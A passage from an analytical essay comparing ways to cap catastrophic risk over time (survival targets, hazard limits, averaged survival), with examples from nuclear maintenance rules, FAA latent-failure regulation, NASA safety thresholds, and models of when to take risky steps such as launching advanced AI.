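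That design also has the lowest hazard rate at every moment if the baseline hazard rises over time. The hazard rate of a stretched design is h₀(t/η)/η. A larger η lowers it by increasing the divisor and by evaluating the baseline hazard at an earlier time, when it is lower.

If the baseline falls, these two effects can work against each other. Suppose design A has a hazard rate of 5% a year in its first year and 0.1% a year afterwards. Design B has the same survival curve stretched to twice the length, so its hazard rate is 2.5% a year for two years and 0.05% a year after that. B is more likely than A to last beyond any given date, but during the second year its hazard rate is 25 times A's.

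Bittner and colleagues consider a rising baseline essential to fatigue, because otherwise a part would become more reliable with use. They allow an exception for a short period of early failures. The assumption is reasonable for worn metal, but other dangers may behave differently.

A single cap can be insufficient even when the same plan is safest at every date. This can happen with Weibull plans with k = 0.5, which have proportional hazards. The safest of them may have 95% survival over a century and still fail the one-year condition. When hazards are proportional, each horizon condition is a ceiling on C, so a plan that meets the lowest ceiling meets every condition. The one-year condition sets the lowest ceiling at k = 0.5, and the hundred-year condition sets it at k = 0.855 or above.

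Alternative plans for a century often lack a common baseline, unlike competing designs for a metal part, which may share one because they crack through the same physical process. For example, moving a dangerous experiment from year 50 to this year changes the shape of the risk profile, so the two plans' hazards aren't proportional and their survival curves aren't stretched versions of each other. The survival targets at early horizons are meant to control this kind of choice.

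### Can an average replace many horizons?

Another way to reduce several conditions to one is to use a weighted average of survival, as Milosevic and colleagues do in training programs. The single condition on this average replaces an endless list of conditions, which set a minimum probability of survival at every step.

Counting from 0, the weight on step t is (1 − γ)γ^t, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. If S_t is the probability of surviving through step t, the average is

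(1 − γ) × (S₀ + γS₁ + γ²S₂ + …).

At γ = 0.99, each step has 1% less weight than the one before, and the steps after the first hundred have about 37% of the total weight.

One condition is much easier to use in training than an endless list of conditions because it needs only one multiplier, a number that sets how much survival counts relative to the program's other goals. In this method, the multiplier acts as a constant bonus for each step survived.

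The averaged condition is weaker, as Milosevic and colleagues prove in an appendix. A minimum survival probability at every step guarantees a minimum average, but the converse is false. Their counterexample is a process that is certain to fail at step m and not before. Its average is 1 − γ^m, which approaches 1 as m grows. At γ = 0.99, a process certain to fail at step 299 has an average of 95%.

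The average can also hide early risk. Take a plan with a 4% risk at the first step and none afterwards. Its survival probability is 96% at every step, so its average is 96% too. A plan with the same risk p at every step has an average of

(1 − γ)(1 − p) / (1 − γ(1 − p)).

At γ = 0.99, this equals 96% when p is about 0.042%. The averaged condition therefore treats a 4% risk at the first step the same as a 0.042% risk at every step forever.

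| Plan, with steps of one year | Survival to year 1 | Survival to year 10 | Survival to year 100 | Survival to year 1,000 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% in year 1, then nothing | 96% | 96% | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| 0.042% every year | 99.96% | 99.6% | 95.9% | 66% | 96% |

The steady plan meets the 1/10/100 target, while the plan with the early risk fails the target's one-year and ten-year conditions. Someone who cares about the next thousand years might still prefer the second plan. We can't use the average to decide who is right, because choosing its weights already means deciding how much late survival makes up for early danger.

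A high enough minimum on average survival would guarantee all three conditions of the 1/10/100 target. The probability of survival never rises over time, so its average can't exceed the probability of surviving the first year. A minimum average of 99.9% therefore guarantees the one-year condition, and it also guarantees the other two. But it would allow a steady risk of only about 0.001% a year, roughly a fiftieth of what the 1/10/100 target permits.

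In the other direction, the 1/10/100 target guarantees an average of only about 61%, because it sets no limit on risk after year 100, and those later years carry more than a third of the weight.

The loss may matter less in the setting Milosevic and colleagues designed the method for, where a program can breach a limit in training and continue. For one simulated walker, the estimated average was about 69%, compared with about 68% when training for survival alone. These results show that the average can be a useful training signal, but not that it would be a suitable safety requirement for an irreversible catastrophe.

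The survival average that Milosevic and colleagues use also can't, in general, limit the expected total size of all breaches. A 5% chance of an enormous breach and a 5% chance of one a hundred times larger both leave the average near 95%, although the expected totals differ by a factor of a hundred. The average does determine the expected total if the accumulated breaches follow an exponential distribution, because that distribution has only one unknown, its scale. The team looked for this pattern in eight other simulated control tasks. Two came closest, and in three the breaches were too rare for a clear answer.

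## Would a limit on the hazard rate be better than survival targets?

Neither a set of survival targets nor an average of survival limits how dangerous a single moment can be. A hazard limit does. It puts a ceiling, λ, on the hazard rate at every moment:

h(t) ≤ λ for all t.

Bittner and colleagues considered three meanings of "most reliable", the strictest of which required a design to have the lowest hazard rate at every moment. A hazard limit requires the rate to stay at or below a fixed number, whatever the rates of rival designs.

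### What a hazard limit permits

If the hazard rate never exceeds λ, the cumulative hazard by time t is at most λt, and so

S(t) ≥ exp(−λt).

A single limit on the hazard rate therefore sets a minimum survival probability for every horizon. Dividing the hundred-year budget by a hundred gives a limit of about 0.0513% a year. A plan that stays within this limit has survival at or above the constant-hazard benchmark, so it meets the 1/10/100 target. The limit also guarantees at least a 90.25% chance of surviving two hundred years, a period the 1/10/100 target does not cover.

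The reverse isn't true, because no finite list of survival conditions puts a ceiling on the hazard rate. Suppose every condition on the list requires less than 100% survival, and let b be the smallest hazard budget among them. A plan can use all of b in a short burst and take no other risk. If the burst lasts for a time d, its hazard rate is b/d, which exceeds any ceiling once d is short enough. Under the 1/10/100 target, b is 0.0010. A plan that uses it up in one hour has a hazard rate of 8.8 per year during that hour, about 17,000 times the limit of 0.0513%, and still meets all three conditions. Requiring 100% survival at every horizon on the list wouldn't help, because the burst could come after the last horizon.

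The conditions of the 1/10/100 target all count from today, so a plan with safe early years can include a dangerous moment later and still meet the target. A hazard limit is equivalent to a survival condition on every stretch of time, whatever its starting date, given survival to that date. Under a hazard limit, earlier safety therefore can't offset later danger.

Of the five plans compared earlier, only the steady one, with a risk of 0.0512% every year, stays within a limit of 0.0513%. The last-decade plan, with no risk for ninety years and then 0.5% a year, reaches about ten times the limit. Yet it gives a higher probability of survival than the steady plan at every date up to year 100. Anyone who cares only about this century and prefers catastrophe later rather than sooner should choose the last-decade plan, even though it breaks the hazard limit.

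### When a spike lowers total risk

A hazard limit can also rule out a change that would make a plan safer. Imagine a plant with a worn backup pump. While the pump stays in service, the hazard rate for a serious accident is 0.01% a year. Replacing the pump would leave the plant without a backup for three days, raising the rate to 0.1% a year during that time. Afterwards, the rate would fall to 0.005% a year.

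| | Leave the worn pump | Replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Highest hazard rate | 0.01% a year | 0.1% a year |
| Cumulative hazard over 1 year | 0.00010 | 0.00006 |
| Cumulative hazard over 10 years | 0.00100 | 0.00051 |

The new pump offsets the added risk of the three dangerous days within two months, and it halves the risk over ten years. But under a hazard limit of 0.02% a year, the plant could keep the worn pump and could not install the new one. Societies may face the same choice with risks that are much harder to measure.

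Raising the limit to 0.1% a year would allow the three-day repair, but it would also allow a plant to run at 0.1% a year permanently, which adds up to a 9.5% risk over a century. Any single limit high enough to allow the repair would be too high for a hundred years of operation.

The conflict is greatest for risks that come all at once. A limit of 0.0513% a year allows a risk of about 1.4 in a million on any one day. If the experiment in the earlier example, with its 2% chance of catastrophe, takes a day, its hazard rate is about 7.4 per year, some 14,000 times the limit. The hazard limit therefore never permits the experiment, while the 1/10/100 target permits it after ten years. If all the risk came at a single instant, no finite hazard limit would allow it, however small the risk was.

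In practice, anyone who sets a hazard limit has to average the rate over some period, such as an hour, a flight or a year. The length of that period matters because a limit of 0.0513% on each year's average would let a plan take the whole year's allowed risk in one second.

### Two limits for nuclear maintenance

Nuclear engineers regularly deal with the repair problem, and they use a rate limit and a budget together. The rate is the core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per year of operation in which a reactor's core overheats and its fuel is severely damaged. For a single reactor, it works as a hazard rate.

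Such accidents are too rare to count at one plant, so engineers calculate their frequency. They list the events that could start an accident, such as a loss of outside power, work out which combinations of further failures would let the core overheat, and add up the frequencies of those combinations. When a crew takes a backup generator out of service, the engineers set the probability that it is unavailable to 1 and calculate again. The calculated frequency may be many times its usual value until the generator returns to service.

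US regulations require plant operators to assess and manage this added risk before they start maintenance. The industry's guidance on how to do so began as the *Industry Guideline for Monitoring the Effectiveness of Maintenance at Nuclear Power Plants* (1993), from a trade body called the Nuclear Management and Resources Council (NUMARC). The figures usually quoted from the guideline's later revisions limit two quantities.

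- **The momentary rate.** Operators should consider carefully before choosing to go above a core damage frequency of about 10⁻³ (one in a thousand) a year.
- **The probability added by each configuration**, meaning each particular set of equipment out of service. Below 10⁻⁶, or one in a million, ordinary working controls are enough. From 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵, operators consider further precautions. Above 10⁻⁵, they should not normally enter the configuration by choice.

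The added probability is approximately the increase in the rate multiplied by its duration. Take a reactor with a baseline of 5 × 10⁻⁵ a year, and a repair that raises its core damage frequency to 10⁻³. The increase is 9.5 × 10⁻⁴ a year, or 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ a day, so the repair adds 10⁻⁵ in about 3.8 days. Smaller increases can last longer:

| Core damage frequency during the work | Time to add 10⁻⁶ | Time to add 10⁻⁵ |
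|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ a year | 7.3 days | 73 days |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ a year | 2.4 days | 24 days |
| 5 × 10⁻⁴ a year | 19 hours | 8.1 days |
| 10⁻³ a year | 9.2 hours | 3.8 days |

Each limit rules out something the other allows. A plant subject only to the budget of 10⁻⁵ could run at a core damage frequency of 1 per year for about five minutes, while one subject only to the rate limit could stay indefinitely at 10⁻³ per year, which is twenty times its baseline risk.

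The pairing also avoids the overreaction of a strict hazard limit. If the catastrophe is core damage, a reactor with a hazard rate of 10⁻³ a year during repairs is at about twice the 0.0513% annual limit that would guarantee the 1/10/100 target. But the 3.8 days of repair add only 0.00001 to the cumulative hazard, about 1% of the target's one-year budget.

Risk can still accumulate over the year, because the budget resets with each configuration. Twenty repairs could each add 9 × 10⁻⁶, which is below 10⁻⁵, and together add 1.8 × 10⁻⁴, more than three times the reactor's baseline risk for the year. Preventing this requires a further limit on the yearly total, which is a survival condition.

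The numbers in the guideline leave room for judgement, as words like "normally" suggest. More generally, *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024), from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, an advocacy group, reports that overall risk measures had informed US nuclear decisions for decades without being a formal requirement. At the time, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was proposing to require them for licensing under new rules known as Part 53.

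### Average and specific risk in aircraft

Aviation regulators also limit a rate, but it is an average. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires that any failure that would cause multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft, be "extremely improbable". This conventionally means an average probability of no more than about 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) per flight hour. If all aircraft of one type fly 50 million hours in total, a failure at that rate has about a 5% chance of happening to at least one of them.

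The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance for manufacturers, defines the average probability of a failure per flight hour as the number of times the failure is expected to occur in the operating life of all aircraft of the type, divided by their total flight hours. Engineers normally calculate it by dividing the probability of the failure during a typical flight by the average flight length in hours.

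This averaging hides changes in the hazard rate within a flight. Suppose a failure can happen only in the last minute before landing and has a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁹ on each five-hour flight. Its average probability is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, but the hazard rate during that minute is 300 times as high.

It also removes differences between flights, which matter more when a fault can go unnoticed. The FAA calls a failure latent if nothing detects or announces it when it occurs. For example, a backup valve may jam, and nobody notices until the next inspection because the main valve still works. In the meantime the aircraft flies normally, but one more failure could destroy it. Engineers call the risk on such a flight a specific risk because it depends on that aircraft's condition.

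In each of three example designs, a catastrophe requires both a hidden fault in the backup and a failure of the main part. Hidden faults arise at a steady rate between inspections, so the average chance that one is present is about half the chance just before an inspection.

| Design | Chance of a hidden fault just before inspection | Chance of main failure per flight hour | Average chance of catastrophe per flight hour |
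|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Weak backup | 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Weak main part | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10⁻³ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

All three meet the limit of 10⁻⁹ and have the same average. But with the weak backup, about one flight in twenty takes off in a state where a single failure would cause disaster. With the weak main part, such flights are extremely rare, but each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe every hour.

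The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule that took effect in September 2024, adds limits for this situation. The agency noted that earlier regulations did not prevent it from certifying an aircraft with a latent failure that could combine with another to cause a catastrophe. It attributed some past accidents and incidents partly to weak design standards for latent failures. Where two failures would together be catastrophic and either could stay hidden for more than one flight, the manufacturer must now show that

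- adding further fault tolerance is impractical,
- once any one latent failure has occurred, the average probability of catastrophe from the remaining failures is "remote", conventionally no more than about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour,
- the probabilities of the latent failures that could combine with each active failure add up to no more than 1 in 1,000.

The weak backup fails the last condition, and the weak main part fails the one before it. The balanced design passes both. The limit on the average is still needed, because a design could pass both conditions and exceed it. A latent failure with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and a remaining risk of 10⁻⁵ per hour would give 10⁻⁸ per hour, ten times the limit.

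An ordinary hazard limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour would not have separated the three designs, because all three satisfy it at every moment. Someone who doesn't know whether the backup works must calculate the hazard rate by multiplying the chance of a hidden fault by the chance of a main failure. For each design, this rate is highest just before an inspection, and even then it is at most 10⁻⁹ per hour. The new conditions separate the designs because they apply to the hazard rate *given* a fault that nobody on board can see.

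Although the designs lead to the same expected number of crashes, one reason to treat them differently is fairness to the passengers on the riskiest flights. Another is the fail-safe principle behind FAA certification, under which designers must assume that any single part may fail on any flight, however unlikely, and make sure that the aircraft would survive. An aircraft with a hidden fault may have lost that protection. Designers can apply the principle without knowing the probabilities of failure, so it also protects against errors in those probabilities.

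The FAA had first proposed a stricter rule, under which manufacturers would have had to eliminate every significant latent failure where practical, and otherwise limit its probability between inspections to 1 in 1,000 where practical. Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, objected that this would apply even to a failure that was dangerous only in combination with three or four others. The FAA agreed and kept the numerical limit only for pairs of failures, as an advisory group had recommended in 2010. Manufacturers must eliminate other significant latent failures or minimize the time they can stay hidden, as far as is practical.

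They are exempt if the system would meet the FAA's limits for catastrophic and slightly less severe failures even with the latent fault present. This alternative applies the full standard to the worst flights as well as the average one. It resembles the nuclear calculation for a generator under repair, in which engineers also set the probability of the fault to 1.

The rule also requires manufacturers to specify mandatory inspections where needed to prevent dangerous failures. More frequent inspection is often the simplest way to reduce this kind of risk. Halving the interval between inspections roughly halves the chance that a hidden fault is present on any given flight, but does not reduce the danger on flights with the fault.

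### A limit that tightens with experience

A constant hazard limit is a poor fit for a new technology whose early versions are the most dangerous. In human spaceflight, NASA lets a new system start at a higher level of risk and requires it to improve to a lower one. *The Role of NASA Safety Thresholds and Goals in Achieving Adequate Safety* (Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues, 2014) describes both levels. The safety threshold is the most risk to the crew that NASA will tolerate in the first flights, and the safety goal is the lower level it considers acceptable for repeated missions. Both usually refer to the probability of losing the crew on a given type of mission.

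This is in effect a per-mission hazard limit that falls over time. It starts high because engineers find many faults only by flying. If the first flight had to meet the long-term goal, the programme might never gain the experience needed to meet it.

The rules that Dezfuli and colleagues describe require a programme to keep working on safety improvements until it meets the goal, but they don't say how quickly the limit must fall. That pace can matter as much as the threshold and the goal. Suppose, for illustration, that the threshold is a 1-in-100 chance of losing the crew on each flight, the goal is 1 in 500, and the programme makes fifty flights.

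| Course of improvement | Chance of fifty flights without losing a crew |
|---|---|
| At the goal from the first flight | 90% |
| At the threshold for ten flights, then at the goal | 83% |
| At the threshold throughout | 61% |

A survival condition over all fifty flights would limit delay. For instance, an 80% requirement would allow the programme to spend ten flights at the threshold, but not all fifty.

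The 1/10/100 target contains a milder allowance of the same kind, since its early conditions permit nearly twice the average hazard rate that its hundred-year condition does. A hazard limit of 0.1% a year for the first ten years and 0.0458% a year for the next ninety would guarantee all three conditions. Compared with a constant limit of 0.0513% a year, it would allow a plan a higher hazard rate in the first decade and a slightly lower one afterwards.

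The calculated risk of a new spacecraft is also likely to be too low, because engineers add up only the accident scenarios they have thought of. Dezfuli and colleagues point out that space systems have consistently run into others that the designers had missed or underestimated, and they count the losses of the space shuttles *Challenger* and *Columbia* among these. They propose subtracting a margin for unknown dangers from the limit. With a limit of 1% per flight and a margin of 0.6 percentage points, the known scenarios could add up to no more than 0.4%. The margin would shrink as flights accumulated, because the unknown dangers would either be discovered or begin to look less likely.

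NASA requires more than staying within the limit. Dezfuli and colleagues explain that a system must also be "as safe as reasonably practicable", which means that making it any safer would require a disproportionate sacrifice in cost, schedule or performance. A programme that has met its goal must still make an easy improvement if it finds one. This second requirement addresses a weakness of both hazard limits and survival targets, which give planners no reason to improve a plan that only just passes.

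### Dividing a cap into equal allotments

A planner who starts with a survival target can arrive at a hazard limit without intending to, usually by dividing the total allowed risk equally among periods. Splitting the hundred-year budget of 0.0513 into a hundred shares gives 0.000513 for each year. Splitting it by the day or the hour keeps the same average rate, and as the periods shrink toward zero, the result is a ceiling of 0.0513% a year on the hazard rate at every moment.

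Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, use an equal division in a proposed method for monitoring AI systems in operation. The method tracks three sources of risk, namely the system's data, its hardware and its model, and assigns each an acceptable level. It aims to keep the probability that any source exceeds its level, at any of the next T time steps, to at most δ. Here the shared quantity is the chance of exceeding an acceptable level of risk, not the chance of a catastrophe. One simple way to meet the overall requirement is to allow each source, at each step, a probability of

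δ / (3T).

With δ at 5% and a hundred steps, there are 300 shares of about 0.017% each. The guarantee follows because the probability that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their probabilities.

Banerjee and Raju call this "a conservative design choice" and say that it need not be efficient. It is conservative partly because adding the probabilities counts a lasting problem once for every step. If there is a 1% chance of a fault that would push one source over its level for all hundred steps, the probabilities add up to 100%, although the chance of any violation is only 1%. A catastrophe that can happen only once doesn't cause this double counting. The equal split is also conservative, for catastrophes too, because a period that needs more than its share can't have it, even if other periods need almost none.

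Small shares also require very accurate estimates. In Banerjee and Raju's result, the monitor's possible error is subtracted from each share, so there is no guarantee if the error is larger than the share. The estimates must be correct to within about 0.017 percentage points with a hundred steps, and to within a tenth of that with a thousand.

According to the standard explanation, aviation's figure of 10⁻⁹ also comes from dividing a total equally, but among causes instead of periods. Regulators wanted an aircraft's systems together to cause no more than one serious accident in ten million flight hours. They assumed that an aircraft had about a hundred possible catastrophic failures and gave each a hundredth of the total. The number of failures was a rough guess, and an aircraft with five hundred could satisfy every individual limit and still exceed the intended total.

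If the allowed risk is divided between years, the effect depends on whether a plan can move risk from one year's share to another. If any unused share expires at the end of the year, the rule is a limit on the average hazard rate in each year. If the plan can carry unused risk forward, the rule requires the probability of survival to the end of every year to be at least as high as under the constant-hazard benchmark. If the plan can also borrow from future years, only the total risk by year 100 matters, so the rule is the single-horizon cap again. The last-decade plan is allowed only if risk can be carried forward, and the rushed plan, which has a 4% risk in the first year, only if it can be borrowed.

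## How do the targets treat early risk taken for the sake of later safety?

The rushed plan gets nothing in return for its 4% risk in the first year. But people often accept some danger now to be safer later. The power plant, for example, would run three riskier days to replace a worn pump. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks, from his book *Superintelligence* (2014), helps with such choices. *State vs. step risk*, on the EA Forum, explains that a state risk comes from being in some condition, and a step risk comes from moving to a new one. The danger of an asteroid strike is a state risk because it accumulates for as long as people can't deflect asteroids. A dangerous experiment is a step risk because people take the risk only once.

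The standard case for front-loaded risk is a step that ends a state risk, meaning a risk that builds up over time. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares such a step to bypass surgery. A patient with severe heart disease has a small chance of dying on any given day, but the chance adds up. The operation carries a much higher risk on one day but, if it succeeds, gives the patient many more years of life. The paper is about when to launch AI far more capable than people, which might kill everyone or remove many other dangers.

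### When should the step come?

Waiting prolongs the state risk, but it may also give people time to make the step safer. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) works out the best time to take the step. He writes about launching superintelligent AI, and notes that the same choice arises with biological research or geoengineering that could bring lasting safety but create a temporary danger.

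Suppose the hazard rate is λ until somebody takes the step, the step carries a risk r(t) that falls over time, and success ends the danger. If the step comes at time t, the overall chance of survival is

exp(−λt) × (1 − r(t)).

Waiting lowers the total risk as long as the chance of surviving the step, 1 − r(t), grows at a percentage rate above the background hazard λ. In Binder's example, λ is 0.1% a year and the risk of the step falls by 10% a year, so the best time to take the step is when its risk has fallen to about 1%. If the risk starts at 5%, that takes about 16 years, and the total risk is 2.6%, compared with 5% for taking the step today.

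This plan meets the 1/10/100 target. A background hazard of 0.1% a year just satisfies the one-year and ten-year conditions, and the total risk over the century is well under 5%. The early conditions don't rule out a safer plan here, because waiting was already the safest.

If the step's risk falls by only 1% a year, waiting adds more danger than it removes, so the safest course is to take the step today and accept a 5% risk. The hundred-year condition allows that, but the ten-year condition forbids the step for a decade. After a decade the step still carries a 4.5% risk, and the background hazard brings the century's total to 5.5%, which is more than the hundred-year condition allows. Any later date is worse, and never taking the step means a 9.5% risk. The target therefore rules out every date, including today, the safest one.

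### Technology and the time spent in danger

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) apply similar reasoning to technology as a whole in *Existential Risk and Growth*. They argue that faster progress usually lowers the chance of ever having an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare.

In their simplest model, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, A. The level always rises, and without limit. If δ(A) is the hazard rate at level A and v(A) is the speed of progress there, civilization spends a time of 1/v(A) on each unit of progress. The cumulative hazard over all future time is then a sum over technology levels instead of years:

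H = ∫ δ(A) / v(A) dA.

Moving twice as fast through a range of levels halves the hazard from that range and leaves the hazard from other levels unchanged. A temporary acceleration therefore lowers the total hazard, unless the total was infinite, in which case catastrophe remains certain. Stopping progress altogether is the worst choice in this model, because the hazard rate then stays above zero forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The hazard rate might be lower at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

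The model gives no reason to expect advanced technology to be safe, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a planner who decides how much consumption to give up for safety. Technology makes the world more dangerous if nobody acts, but it also makes people richer, so they have less use for further consumption and more to lose. The planner spends nothing on safety at first, then more and more. The hazard rate rises and then falls, a pattern Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an existential risk Kuznets curve. It falls fast enough to give a chance of lasting survival only if extra consumption loses its value quickly as people grow richer.

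Their simulation starts from a present-day hazard rate of 0.1% a year and gives civilization about a 65% chance of long-term survival. A sudden leap equal to ten years of progress would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. But the hazard rate keeps rising for about 25 more years, and the leap brings the more dangerous years closer, so risk over the next ten years rises from about 1.1% to 1.3%. A ten-year cap of 1.2% would forbid the leap even though it improves the long-term odds.

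### The same path at double speed

A simpler example shows how the conflict arises. Suppose the hazard rate rises steadily from zero to 0.2% a year over fifty years, as technology becomes more dangerous, and then falls steadily to zero by year 100, as protective technology catches up. On a second path, the same changes happen twice as fast, so the hazard rate reaches the same peak in year 25 and returns to zero in year 50.

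| Years from now | Risk so far, original speed | Risk so far, double speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002% | 0.004% |
| 10 | 0.20% | 0.40% |
| 25 | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.9% |

The fast path has the higher cumulative risk until year 50, when the survival curves cross, and the lower cumulative risk afterwards. Only the fast path meets a cap of 6% over a hundred years, but it exceeds a cap of 0.3% over ten years, so neither path meets a target that includes both caps.

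However, early conditions don't always favour the slower path. The fast path meets the 1/10/100 target, but the original path doesn't. The fast path's ten-year risk is 0.40%, well below the permitted 1%.

Both paths peak at a hazard of 0.2% a year, so any hazard limit either permits both or forbids both, even though one carries about half the total risk of the other.

The conflict between the 6% and 0.3% caps also depends on which plans are available. If planners had to keep one constant speed, the ten-year cap would allow at most 1.50 times the original speed and the hundred-year cap would require at least 1.62 times, so no speed would meet both. If they could change speed, they could meet both caps by keeping the original speed for ten years and then doubling it, with a risk of 0.20% over the decade and 5.0% over the century. The delay adds only about 0.1 percentage points to the century's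 risk, because the first ten years of the path are so safe that hurrying through them gains very little. A similar delay can't meet both caps for Binder's step when its risk falls slowly, because all the danger of the step comes at once.

Whether a century counts as a long horizon depends on how long the danger lasts. If the original path took 400 years instead of 100, with the same peak, its risk over the first century would be 4.9%, and doubling the speed would raise it to 9.5%. The 6% cap would then allow only the slow path, even though that path's eventual risk is 33%, compared with 18% for the fast path. Trammell and Aschenbrenner avoid this problem because their result concerns survival over unlimited time.

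### When speed adds danger

The argument so far assumes that the hazard rate depends only on how advanced technology is. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider risk from the act of developing technology, such as an experiment that might go wrong. They let the hazard rate at each technology level vary with the speed of progress raised to a power ζ (zeta), so doubling the speed multiplies that rate by 2^ζ. Doubling the speed also halves the time civilization spends at each level, so it multiplies the total hazard by 2^(ζ−1).

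If ζ is zero, only the level matters, and doubling the speed halves the cumulative hazard. If ζ is 1, as in the economist Chad Jones's "Russian roulette" model of technology, each experiment carries the same risk however many others are under way, so speed doesn't change the cumulative hazard. If ζ is above 1, experiments are more dangerous when people hurry or run many at once, so greater speed raises the cumulative hazard.

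Safety may also depend on things that faster technology does not speed up, such as laws and institutions. If dangerous technology in the example arrives twice as fast but protection still arrives on its original schedule, the hazard rate reaches 0.2% in year 25, stays there until year 50, and then declines over fifty years.

| Assumption | Risk over 10 years | Risk over 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Original speed | 0.20% | 9.5% |
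| Double speed, only the technology level matters (ζ = 0) | 0.40% | 4.9% |
| Double speed, each experiment carries a fixed risk (ζ = 1) | 0.80% | 9.5% |
| Double speed, hazard grows with the square of speed (ζ = 2) | 1.6% | 18.1% |
| Double speed, protection keeps to its original dates | 0.40% | 11.8% |

Doubling the speed raises ten-year risk in every case and lowers hundred-year risk in only one. Under the other assumptions, it makes neither the early nor the late target easier to meet.

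Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge these exceptions. In their example of safety that depends on the calendar date, speeding up technology can reduce the chance of lasting survival from positive to zero. They stress that their main result applies to a balanced acceleration, and that speeding up vaccines while slowing the tools for engineering pathogens might do more good than changing the pace of everything. They also find that a good policy response can make acceleration safer even when ζ is above 1, because faster progress prompts more precautions. But that finding relies partly on precautions that each protect against several experiments at once, such as monitoring wastewater for new diseases, rather than safety equipment that every laboratory needs.

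Real dangers probably mix states and steps. Suppose that 0.08 of the original path's cumulative hazard of 0.10 comes from the technology level and 0.02 from experiments with ζ = 2. At c times the original speed, the total is

0.08/c + 0.02c.

The century's risk is lowest at double speed, where it falls from 9.5% to 7.7%. At four times the original speed, it is back to 9.5%. In the newer version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the least risk is typically positive and may easily be high. They add, in a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), that the safest rate can be finite when hazard rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments.

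Faster growth has no long-term safety benefit if the hazard rate never falls. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes a version of AI-driven growth in which the extinction hazard rises with the logarithm of consumption. When consumption grows exponentially, the hazard rate rises by the same amount every year. Extinction is eventually certain at any positive growth rate, but faster growth brings it sooner and makes the survival target at every horizon harder to meet.

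### A pause that pays for itself

Delay can also reduce risk at every horizon. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a company developing advanced AI, where the catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control. Operating the current AI model carries a state risk, and moving to a stronger one carries a step risk. Slower development by itself adds state risk and leaves step risk unchanged. But safety research takes time, and the knowledge it builds lowers both risks for every later AI model.

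The main figures in Gan's scenario come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which puts the chance of catastrophe at 75% if the critical period of development runs at full speed and takes 18 months. That corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386. A one-year pause at the start adds only 0.018, because the first AI model is not yet very dangerous. The knowledge gained during the pause cuts the hazard of later development to 0.493, and the overall risk falls to 40%. The paused path also has a lower cumulative hazard at every date along the way, so it would do no worse than the full-speed path whichever horizons were chosen.

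The 40% is another of the group's judgements, and Gan chose the productivity of safety research to reproduce it, so it is not evidence that a pause would work this well. Whether a strict safety rule is achievable depends on that productivity. Gan combines a hazard limit of about 0.049 a month with a deadline that lets every stage of development arrive at most a year late, so that a rival can't overtake. Without any safety knowledge, the last AI model's hazard would be 57 times the limit. At the assumed productivity, gaining enough knowledge takes at least 17 months with all the company's computing power, and the deadline allows 30 months in total. If research is half as productive, it takes at least 34 months, and no plan can meet both the limit and the deadline.

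### Reasons to protect the early years

The early conditions protect the time in which people can learn. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a technology that may turn out to be harmful and argues that expanding it slowly lets people learn more about the harms and gives them more time to reduce those harms. The model assumes that this reduction is easier while the technology is still small.

The timing of the danger also matters to people now alive. On the double-speed path, someone with forty years left has a 4.5% chance of seeing the catastrophe, compared with 3.1% at the original speed, and would die before the fast path became the safer one. Planners may not share that person's interests. Binder points out that a government worried about its own survival may take a dangerous step earlier than is best for humanity. With Binder's numbers, a government that sees a 1% annual threat to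 itself would take the step once its risk fell to about 9%, although it would be best for humanity to wait until the risk reached 1%.

This argument weakens if the living would share in the later safety. Bostrom assumes that people have forty years left on average and that a successful superintelligence could extend this to about 1,400 by curing ageing. Launching today would then raise average life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone was below 97%. Waiting can still be better if it makes the launch safer. He also finds that giving less weight to later years of life favours a longer delay, unless life after a launch would be much better than life now. He considers only the interests of existing people and leaves future generations for other work. One critic in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* objects that the calculation assumes away nearly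 all the moral and practical problems.

Another reason for early conditions is that the promised safety may never arrive. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that we are in a brief dangerous period that will be followed by a much safer one. According to a summary of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, he thinks the Kuznets curve is the best argument for that view, but objects that Aschenbrenner's earlier version of the model attributed the danger to consumption, when the worst risks are more likely to come from technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that their current model avoids this objection because technology itself raises the hazard rate. They concede that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their result, and they cite Shulman and Thornley's argument that governments' actual response to existential risk is far from the best one.

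In the double-speed example, the risk over the century depends heavily on the promised decline in the hazard rate. If the rate stayed at its peak instead, the risk would be 16.1% on the fast path and 13.9% on the original one. The fast path is still safer over the century if the decline has at least a 31% chance of happening, but to meet the 6% cap, planners would need to be about 90% sure of it. The ten-year risk is the same whether or not the decline happens, so a ten-year condition doesn't depend on a promise that planners could repeat every year.

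### What early conditions can cost

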